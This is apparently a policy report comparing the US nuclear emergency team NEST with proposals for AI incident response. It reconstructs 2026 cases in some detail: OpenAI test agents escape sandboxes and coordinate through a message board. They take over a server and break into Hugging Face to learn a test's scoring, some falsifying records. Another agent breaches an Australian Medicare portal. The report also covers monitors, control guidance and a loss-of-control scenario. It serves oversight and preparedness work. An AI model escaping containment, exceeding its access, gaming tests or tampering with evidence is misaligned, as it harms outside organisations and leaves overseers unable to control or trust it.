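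| Year | What raised the alarm | Outcome | Radioactive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Letter claiming a bomb was in New York | Nobody collected the fake ransom | None found |
| 1975 | Letter to the Union Oil Company | FBI caught the writer, who was convicted | None found |
| 1979 | Letter and vial left at a North Carolina nuclear plant | Police arrested an employee | Stolen low-enriched uranium |
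| 2001 | Intelligence about a bomb heading for New York | A search of almost four years found nothing | None found |
| 2002 | Powder in toy soldiers | Scientists corrected the first readings | Depleted uranium |
| 2005 | Radiation alarm at a port in Sri Lanka | Inspectors found industrial equipment in Mumbai | Commercial neutron source |

Three of the six cases involved real radioactive material, but none of it could have fuelled a nuclear bomb in its existing form. The paper probably covers the more interesting cases, so the share of all threats that involve radioactive material is almost certainly lower than half.

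NEST's scientists judged a threat partly by whether its writer seemed to understand nuclear physics, and investigators checked whether the claims were true. In 1979 the writer of a letter claimed to have more than 66 kilograms of uranium from a uranium plant and demanded $100,000. The plant confirmed that the uranium was missing. The FBI sent the letter to Murray Miron, an expert in psycholinguistics at Syracuse University, while NEST's scientists studied the technical evidence. Together they correctly concluded that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. Police arrested an employee, who led them to the cans of uranium in a nearby field.

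A vague intelligence report was much harder to resolve. In October 2001 the CIA told President George W. Bush that, according to a source called "Dragonfire", terrorists might have a Soviet nuclear weapon, possibly on its way to New York. NEST and the FBI began searching the city day and night in vans fitted with radiation detectors. If a reading was high enough, a van with a more precise instrument came to check it, and scientists at the laboratories reviewed the results. The list of warehouses, storage units and other targets grew to more than 900, and when the searchers reached the end of it, they started again.

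The teams never recorded a reading that seriously worried them. That does not prove there was no bomb, since shielding or distance can hide a source. The search shows that NEST could keep an operation going for years, but not how likely the teams would have been to find a real weapon.

The Sri Lankan alarm came closer to a real test. The reading was consistent with a shielded plutonium weapon or a harmless commercial source, and by the time anyone could investigate, the container had left on one of as many as six ships. NEST members moved quickly, boarding one ship before it reached Hamburg and two more off the US East Coast, but found nothing. Indian authorities had already inspected a container of scrap metal in Mumbai and declared it clean. American officials persuaded them to look again with better equipment, and they found the neutron source that the first inspection had missed.

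### Damaged weapons and bombs

NEST has more experience with American nuclear weapons than with terrorists' bombs. In September 1980 a technician dropped a socket into a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and punctured a fuel tank. The fuel exploded the next morning and threw a nine-megaton warhead into a ditch. Military bomb disposal staff wanted to pull it out with a chain. Scientists from the Accident Response Group insisted on X-raying it first, although the military commander told them to "get out of the way". The X-ray confirmed that the warhead was safe to move.

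The scientists' insistence may not have changed the outcome, since the warhead turned out to be safe, but it meant the military knew the weapon's condition before moving it. The accident was the last of its kind, so the group has gone 46 years without a publicly known test against a newly damaged US weapon. It has still had to deal with old ones. In 2015 NEST advised divers who searched without success for a hydrogen bomb that a crew had dropped off the coast of Georgia in 1958.

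A few weeks before the Damascus accident, NEST helped the FBI and the military deal with a homemade bomb at Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe. The bomb contained nearly 1,000 pounds of dynamite and no nuclear material, and its builder wanted $3 million. Specialists studied it for more than 30 hours and evacuated the area before trying to disable it by remote control, but it exploded and destroyed a large part of the building.

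The bomb at Harvey's is the most serious publicly known case in which NEST helped against a complex live device. The evacuation succeeded, but the attempt to disable the bomb failed. That failure led NEST to improve its equipment later, though the public evidence for those improvements comes from development work and exercises. No public account describes NEST finding or disabling a terrorist's nuclear device.

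### What secrecy leaves out

The government classifies almost everything about NEST's work on nuclear terrorism, so the lack of a public case does not prove that there has never been one. Public accounts of known operations can also be incomplete. Early reports suggested that the search of New York ended after a few weeks, but declassified records later showed that it had lasted nearly four years. The Coast Guard did not explain why it was inspecting the two ships in 2005. The discovery of a real nuclear bomb would be much harder to keep secret, but an interrupted plot or the recovery of a small amount of stolen material might never become public.

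Another problem is that NEST has reasons to publicise its successful missions. Smith told NPR that knowing about NEST helps "people sleep at night", and hopes that talking about its work will deter adversaries. NNSA's regional updates are useful for finding small incidents, but they read like lists of achievements and rarely mention late arrivals or bad advice. The most revealing accounts of failure are Kraus's technical slides and the Seattle investigation, neither of which was written to advertise NEST.

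The public record is therefore strongest for measuring radiation and advising officials after an accident. It includes independent details, such as the university's complaints in Seattle, as well as the responders' own accounts. It gives reasonable support to NEST's work on small radiological incidents, although nobody outside the government can calculate a success rate without a full list of calls. The 1979 case is impressive evidence for threat assessment, but the public cannot see how often the scientists dismissed a threat that deserved more attention or pursued one that did not. The evidence is weakest for finding a terrorist's nuclear bomb in time and making it safe, the mission NEST was named for and is best known for.

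## What the AI incidents of 2026 required of responders

Governments have half a century of experience with nuclear emergencies, but very little with AI ones. Three events in the summer of 2026 give an early idea of the work involved. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models and data. Another OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The US government forced Anthropic, another frontier developer, to withdraw two of its models over a reported weakness, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was.

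Both break-ins appear to fit the definition of an AI control incident that US agencies published that October. The three events overlapped. The agent broke into the Medicare portal while Anthropic's models were withdrawn, and OpenAI discovered that break-in only when it reviewed its agents' past activity after the Hugging Face attack.

| Date in 2026 | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Hugging Face | OpenAI staff see an agent reach the internet without permission |
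| 12 June | Anthropic | The US government forces the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 19 June | Medicare | An OpenAI agent breaches the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| 27 June | Hugging Face | An alarm leads OpenAI's responders to the test, which continues |
| 30 June | Anthropic | The withdrawal ends |
| 5 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server |
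| 7 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI makes its role public |
| 12 August | Medicare | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date |
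| 26 August | Hugging Face | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 10 September | Medicare | OpenAI emails the Australian agency that runs the portal |
| 15 September | Medicare | The agency confirms the weakness |
| About 19 September | Medicare | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | Medicare | News of the breach becomes public in Australia |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

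The attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to see everything its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they got around both barriers. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

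The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their assignment.

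OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs but did not recognise them as parts of one problem. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server that supplied software to the sandboxes. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it with a rebuilt version and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

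Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, which the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI tools. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI did not notice until well after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's own chronology supports their account.

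OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, which at first seemed unrelated. Responders then found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their own records.

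Each company had part of the evidence. An agency that received reports from both might have connected them sooner, but OpenAI would first have had to realise that its trouble in early July was worth reporting.

In the companies' accounts, governments played little part in the response. The FBI knew of the break-in, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about it on 24 July. OpenAI says its outside help came from lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI chose when to stop the tests, when to shut down the model and which records outsiders could see.

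### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on an investigation on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood went to OpenAI's offices. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request records, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

| Visit | Records available | State of the investigation |
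|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, rising to about 285, and later the full message board | Too little time and too many gaps for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and the message board | A sample shows that most of the agents' activity is missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | Nearly all the relevant agents are included |

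METR found the gap by checking the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. It picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts, METR drew a new sample and believed it had traced 99 of 100 messages.

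If the work had ended after the planned two days, the outside investigators' account would have been based on less than a third of the activity. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but they had no power to insist on returning. A government team would need the right to ask for more records and enough technical skill to know when something is missing.

There was also too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credit from the company. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold and provide a version without the filters that normally restrict cybersecurity work. Negotiating that kind of access during an emergency would badly delay outside responders.

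GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of investigator because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes, including leaving a lot of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of records. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR didn't catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

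The agreement restricted METR to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. That left out the agents' earlier behaviour in training and most of their later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

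OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no fee, but it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but much weaker evidence of how well OpenAI managed them. It was published more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An investigation at that pace can help prevent the next incident, but people trying to stop one in progress need answers much sooner.

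### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

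The Australian Signals Directorate published its warning about the Hugging Face attack five weeks later. At the time, neither the Directorate nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had already entered an Australian government system. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August.

On 10 September OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for public tips about security weaknesses. Staff checked the inbox once a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. They saw the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September.

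According to the email, the model had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, or kept a way back in. The company offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Services Australia had the skill to check its own server. Its security staff began testing the weakness on the Monday, and on the Tuesday they confirmed it and notified the Australian Signals Directorate. But only OpenAI had the agent's transcript, and Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

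In Australian time, about 92 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing about it. For the first 54 or so, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. The company took another 29 days to email anyone, and the news then took nine days to get through the Australian government to the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days, and an emergency contact staffed around the clock could have shortened the nine. Neither would have shortened the first 54, because OpenAI needed to monitor its agents more closely to record the breach sooner.

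OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the access and its handling of the response. It had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start checking its server.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He also had to reassure the public before the facts were complete, and was careful to say only that nobody believed "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems might also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*,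 2026).

The Australian government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI would send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee. At the inquiry, OpenAI admitted that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). These steps put pressure on the company after the event, but during the first days officials depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them.

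### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were unavailable for 18 days. The government considered the reported weakness serious enough to justify the withdrawal, but Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Officials had far more control here than in either break-in, but a harder technical judgement to make. They risked leaving a dangerous model in use if they underestimated the weakness, or needlessly taking a useful one away from customers if they overestimated it.

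Neither side was well placed to settle the argument. Anthropic knew the models best but had a commercial interest in making them available again, and the government, which was responsible for public safety, had a reason to defend an order it had already given.

Outside specialists could have narrowed the disagreement by trying to reproduce the weakness and measuring what it let someone do that other tools did not. They could also have tested how much skill it took to exploit and whether a proposed repair worked. Both sides would then have been arguing from the same test results, though officials would still have had to decide how much risk the public should accept.

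The end of the withdrawal does not show who was right. Officials might let a model return because the company has repaired it, because new tests show less danger than they feared, or because the two sides have compromised. A published assessment by people who worked for neither side would help outsiders tell which of these happened.

### How representative the three cases are

The public knows about the two break-ins largely because OpenAI eventually disclosed them. Other incidents may stay hidden longer. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

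The published cases are also only a small part of the total. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before it investigated this one, and it wants companies to log them systematically. Nobody can use three well-known events to estimate how often a government team would have to respond or how many people it would need.

Some of the evidence about the break-ins comes from sources other than OpenAI. Hugging Face kept its own records, and the Australian documents show the government's delays as well as the company's. But the accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report on the attack (Fortune, 2026), and METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied.

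Both break-ins also involved agents that the same company was training or testing. The known harm was limited, and the agents had stopped attacking the outside organisation before its government got involved. Responders might face very different problems if agents were disrupting a hospital or a power grid, or if the company could not shut them down. These cases are more useful for working out which jobs need doing than for judging whether anyone could do them in time.

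### Work for an outside response team

Outside experts did some of this work in 2026 and could have done more. The timings below are estimates based on the three cases.

| Task | What the team would need | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Secure copies of logs, messages and the model | First hours |
| Judge severity | A way to reproduce the problem and test the model | First hours and days |
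| Confirm containment | A list of affected systems and permission to test repairs | Before the company resumes work |
| Reconstruct events | Complete records, computing power and access to staff | Days to weeks |
| Advise officials | Findings that it can share and explain plainly | Throughout |

#### Preserving evidence

AI agents can damage the evidence of their own actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of its set, in which agents had falsified small parts of the record while experimenting with ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Technical resets had also erased some activity. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems to alter messages fairly easily. METR thinks the agents probably did not alter any, but cannot rule it out.

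A response team would therefore want the logs copied to a place the agents could not reach before the company began its repairs. OpenAI did preserve the compromised server's storage on 5 July. The model is also evidence. Locking it away was a sensible precaution, but it prevented METR from testing how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. A secure facility where approved investigators could run the model would allow both containment and testing.

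In the Medicare case, the portal's records would have been nearly three months old before anyone in Australia knew they mattered. Many organisations delete such records on a schedule, so evidence can be lost before a late warning arrives.

#### Judging severity

The decision to let ExploitGym continue on 27 June looks bad in hindsight. Outsiders might have made the same mistake, since the attack on Hugging Face was still two weeks away and the activity then appeared confined to OpenAI's systems. But they would have had less reason to protect the test schedule, and a team that had seen similar incidents at other companies might have recognised the pattern.

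OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI's staff received alerts in June and July, and the tests still went ahead. The company's new rule for the most severe alerts may be a more important change. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm.

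No government team could travel to a company and reach a judgement in 30 minutes, so the company has to make the first decision. Outsiders would be more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to restart a test or, as in Anthropic's case, whether a model should stay in use.

#### Confirming containment

OpenAI's record is a good reason to have someone else check the repairs. After rebuilding the compromised server, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents had reached the internet again by early on 8 July. On 19 July a different experimental model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down everything that used the main model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version.

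An outside team could have tried to break through the repaired barriers before the tests resumed. It could also have asked for an inventory of every copy of the model and checked it against the company's computing records. These checks would delay research, which is one reason a company might be tempted to skip them.

#### Reconstructing events

Early explanations of an incident can be wrong and lead responders to the wrong remedy. In July, reports on the Hugging Face attack described agents trying to steal the answers to a test. After reading the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to address that motive.

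Responders needed expertise beyond network security. OpenAI writes that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding to such behaviour can require people who work on alignment (making models behave as intended) and on the later stages of training. A team with only one of these skills could have missed either why the agents attempted the break-in or how far they had got.

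#### Advising officials

Officials need to know what has happened, what could happen next and how confident the experts are. In September, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An adviser who had seen the company's evidence could have told ministers which statements might turn out to be wrong.

Australia already had an AI Safety Institute that might have helped with this, but the institute and other offices did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Services Australia had handled the email as an ordinary security tip, and its staff spent much of that time confirming that the weakness was real.

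## AI response bodies, proposals and exercises

Several US bodies could help respond to an AI control incident. CAISI tests models, the NSA and CISA have long experience of network security, and in October 2026 President Donald Trump created a White House task force to coordinate government work on AI. None has announced that it has AI specialists on call, a set time for sending them out or the power to enter a company.

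### Who could respond in the United States today

CAISI has the closest working contact with the models. In August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Testers who have already used a model would need less time to judge a reported weakness in it. But an agreement to test a model does not in itself give testers the right to read the developer's logs, question its engineers or come back for missing records, all of which METR needed at OpenAI.

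To be available at all hours, the centre would also need many more people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes at least four full-time people, and probably five once they take leave. Covering five specialities would take about 25. An on-call system like NEST's is much cheaper because the specialists can sleep at home and do other work until they are called.

CISA is strongest at helping organisations that attackers have broken into. It can give technical help to private companies as well as federal agencies, but only on request. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October guidance on control incidents. Both agencies could trace how an AI agent moved through a network, but they would probably need help to explain why it behaved that way.

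Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that Clayton will lead the force, which will report to the president and his chief of staff. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) also lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries as members.

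These people could quickly settle a dispute between departments in a crisis, but they could not examine an agent's transcripts themselves. Kupor may be the most useful member for building a reserve, since the personnel office could make it easier to appoint outside engineers for a few weeks.

The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the task force would have. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

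The day after the announcement, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA is missing from the project. The omission is strange because the task force is supposed to work with the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, and CISA already does so.

The national laboratories have a narrower role. Because they work on testing AI models, NNSA's nuclear specialists could help judge a claim that a model had given someone a workable bomb design.

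Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the Defense Department, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. The team is less like NEST than its name suggests. It grew out of a group that mostly coordinates the repair of software flaws, which does not require a right to enter anyone's premises.

The government has shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model, as it did with Anthropic in June. Entering a company to copy its records requires a different power. Police can get a search warrant if they suspect a crime, but a search is a poor way to start working with engineers after an accident.

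For now the administration relies mainly on cooperation. In the week before he announced the task force, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord. According to Fortune, the accord would in effect have the industry police itself. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for mandatory standards and independent testing, including tests of whether models can escape their sandboxes. Those measures might prevent some incidents, but they would not provide responders for the rest.

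### The October 2026 practices

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It followed a summer in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls it the government's most detailed security guidance for test environments.

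Much of the advice on preparation deals with weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exploited. Companies should limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, run each test on infrastructure they discard afterwards. They should look for places where an agent could leave something for later use, and route any necessary internet access through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit security mistakes.

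Two of the recommendations could save a lot of time in an emergency. A company should write down how it intends to respond to particular scenarios and enforce those responses automatically, and it should build ways to block or shut down agents quickly. If managers have already agreed that an agent's unauthorised use of the internet ends the test, the on-call engineer doesn't have to persuade them during the incident. The agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been told about the risks.

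#### Drills and evidence

The one-sentence recommendation on drills is that companies should run drills and simulations covering detection, response, recovery and reporting. It doesn't specify how often to hold drills or what counts as passing one, so a company could comply by holding either an hour's discussion or a full technical rehearsal.

The fifth practice is collecting and keeping evidence, and the sixth is shutting down unwanted activity. These can conflict, because wiping a server to stop an agent may destroy the record of what it did, and waiting to copy everything first gives the agent more time. A company needs to practise both together on its own systems to find out how long the copying takes.

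The amount of evidence is another problem. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against depending on AI monitors alone. An outside response team would face the same problem, and would also need people to check samples of its AI tools' findings.

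The agencies also advise companies to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its records before OpenAI knew about the attack. A well-publicised contact at OpenAI who was competent to act on a report might have brought the two investigations together sooner.

#### Notifying the government

Practices eight to ten cover coordination with affected parties, notice to the government and information for the public. They are voluntary, so a company that kept a discovery to itself for a month, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, would be ignoring advice but not breaking a rule.

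Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It requires covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but the duty does not take effect until detailed regulations are in force. Those regulations were still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA had meanwhile added more technical detail to its reporting form. Even once in force, the regulations will probably not cover control incidents in which no agent attacks a computer system.

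Companies also need to know which events count as control incidents. The guidance covers uninstructed actions that affect no one outside the company, but the press release about it (NSA, 2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A manager who read only the press release might not count an event like the 5 July takeover of OpenAI's internal server, which was one of the best early warnings of the Hugging Face attack.

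The agencies list a common system of severity scores as future work. Until there is one, each company has to set its own scale, and two companies may give very different scores to the same kind of event.

A severity scale matters because there may be far too many incidents for a government team to attend in person. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier developers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. A thousand in three months would be about 11 a day. NEST gets an unexpected event or a question from a local responder about once a week. An AI team would therefore need some equivalent of Triage, with staff who could handle most reports remotely and travel only for the few that required it.

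### What the main proposals would build

Proposals for a stronger federal response began well before the incidents of 2026. They differ mainly in whether they would give the government a technical team, an office responsible for planning, or legal powers over companies.

#### A rapid response team at a research centre

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president, suggested an AI Lead Rapid Response Team in October 2023. NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) proposes that the Commerce Department lead a group of sponsoring agencies, possibly including the Defense and Energy departments. The team would work at a federally funded research and development centre, which the government sponsors and an outside organisation runs.

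This proposal is the closest to NEST in legal form, because the weapons laboratories are also federally funded research and development centres. The committee chose this type of institution because its staff can do government work while exchanging confidential information with companies. They could also handle open, restricted and classified work in one place, which would help if an incident at a private company turned out to involve a biological or nuclear threat.

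The committee's model was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, founded it in 1988 (the committee says the mid-1980s) after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted computers across the early internet. CERT was placed inside the existing Software Engineering Institute and had basic capabilities within several months. Other agencies later shared the cost.

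The rapid response team would spend much of its time on slower work than its name suggests. It would catalogue incidents, test models, recommend fixes, develop training for federal employees and help set research priorities. The committee also wanted it to coordinate responses to threats, but did not set a response time or propose giving it the power to demand evidence.

#### An emergency unit inside government

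*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends a unit that would be closer to senior officials. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers when an emergency began. The proposal draws much of its inspiration from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for threats without knowing when they will come or exactly what they will look like.

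Wasil and colleagues worked from three imagined emergencies. In one, an AI system escapes human control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. The theft is the hardest to respond to, since nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Wasil and colleagues therefore treat protecting weights as part of emergency preparedness.

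The loss-of-control scenario starts at a company whose model has made its AI research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model could soon deceive the people overseeing it and break out of the company's systems. Managers fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them, so they keep using the model. Some worried employees want to tell the government but don't know whom to contact.

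Several of the recommendations are meant to get that information out of the company. Officials would regularly interview employees of frontier developers, and at least one government hotline would have staff trained to recognise an AI emergency. Auditors would work inside the companies with privileged access to security information, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors work at nuclear power plants.

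The resident auditors are probably the most valuable part of the plan. RAND found little outside checking of developers' own monitoring, and an emergency unit in Washington cannot respond to an incident nobody has reported to it. An auditor at OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the test was continuing after the alarm. But an auditor who spends years in one company may become too sympathetic to it, so the government would need to rotate auditors.

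#### A legal duty to report

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research made the 24-hour reporting proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Ortega would also require a developer to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a frontier model does not pose an unacceptable threat, before releasing the model. The case might include the claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting.

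Under the 24-hour rule, the developer would have to report anything that weakened a claim in the case, even if nobody was harmed. This is a clever way to define an incident because it makes the developer say in advance what would prove it wrong. But the definition then depends on how well the developer wrote the case, because a vague claim is hard to weaken.

After the immediate response, a government agency would have the authority to investigate. Ortega proposes extensive "black-box" access, in which investigators give the model inputs and study what it produces, and some "white-box" access to its inner workings. The white-box access would mainly speed up the black-box tests, because researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's reasons from its inner workings. The agency could then order improvements at every relevant developer, not only the one that had the incident.

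Ortega bases these powers on existing US arrangements. The nuclear example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the life sciences examples are the rules on genetic engineering and dangerous biological agents. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration makes rules afterwards.

The proposal applies only to models that a company has released to the public, although Ortega notes that security cases could in principle cover internal use. This is a large gap, because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from an experimental model that OpenAI did not mean to release. The regime as written would have missed the most serious published incident of 2026. A law drafted now should also cover models in training and testing.

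#### How the proposals compare

| | NAIAC | Wasil and colleagues | Ortega |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main creation | Rapid response team | Emergency unit, hotline and resident auditors | Mandatory incident regime |
| Source of staff | Federally funded research centre | Federal government | Government agency |
| Trigger | New threats, incidents and weaknesses | Warnings from companies; agreed "red lines" | Event that weakens a security case |
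| Authority | Cooperation with companies | Privileged access for auditors | Compulsory notice, access and improvements |
| Main model | CERT | Emergency planning and nuclear inspection | Nuclear, aviation and life-science rules |
| Main costs | Team shared between agencies, using existing funds where possible | Permanent staff in government and at companies | Investigators, plus companies' compliance |

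The two plans are largely complementary. The committee would create a technical team without the power to demand evidence, while Ortega would create that power but says little about who would use it at short notice. Neither plan, nor the emergency unit, relies mainly on borrowing specialists from AI companies the way NEST borrows them from laboratories.

The advisory committee did not estimate the cost of its team, but by a rough calculation a part-time reserve might not cost much. If 100 specialists each spent a tenth of their working time on training and duty, and the government paid their employers $500,000 per full-time year, their time would cost $5 million a year. METR used about $400,000 in computing credit at OpenAI, so ten investigations on that scale would add $4 million. The total of $9 million is about 3 per cent of NEST's budget line for 2026, but excludes secure rooms, coordinators,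 travel and insurance.

On the same assumption, two full-time auditors at each of five companies would cost another $5 million. The difficult part would be finding 100 people who know frontier models well and persuading their employers to let them investigate a competitor.

### The case against a new body

The simplest objection to a new agency is that too many government bodies already share responsibility for the problem. CAISI, the NSA and CISA wrote the October guidance together, and the White House task force oversees a different set of departments. A new agency would be one more organisation for a company to call in an emergency. In Seattle, the delay after the caesium release came largely from confusion over who was in charge, and adding another agency would not have helped.

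A new agency would also have to compete for staff with CAISSI and the companies. To avoid duplication, the advisory committee wanted its team to cover only risks unique to AI. It cited budget constraints as one reason to build on existing research centres and funding.

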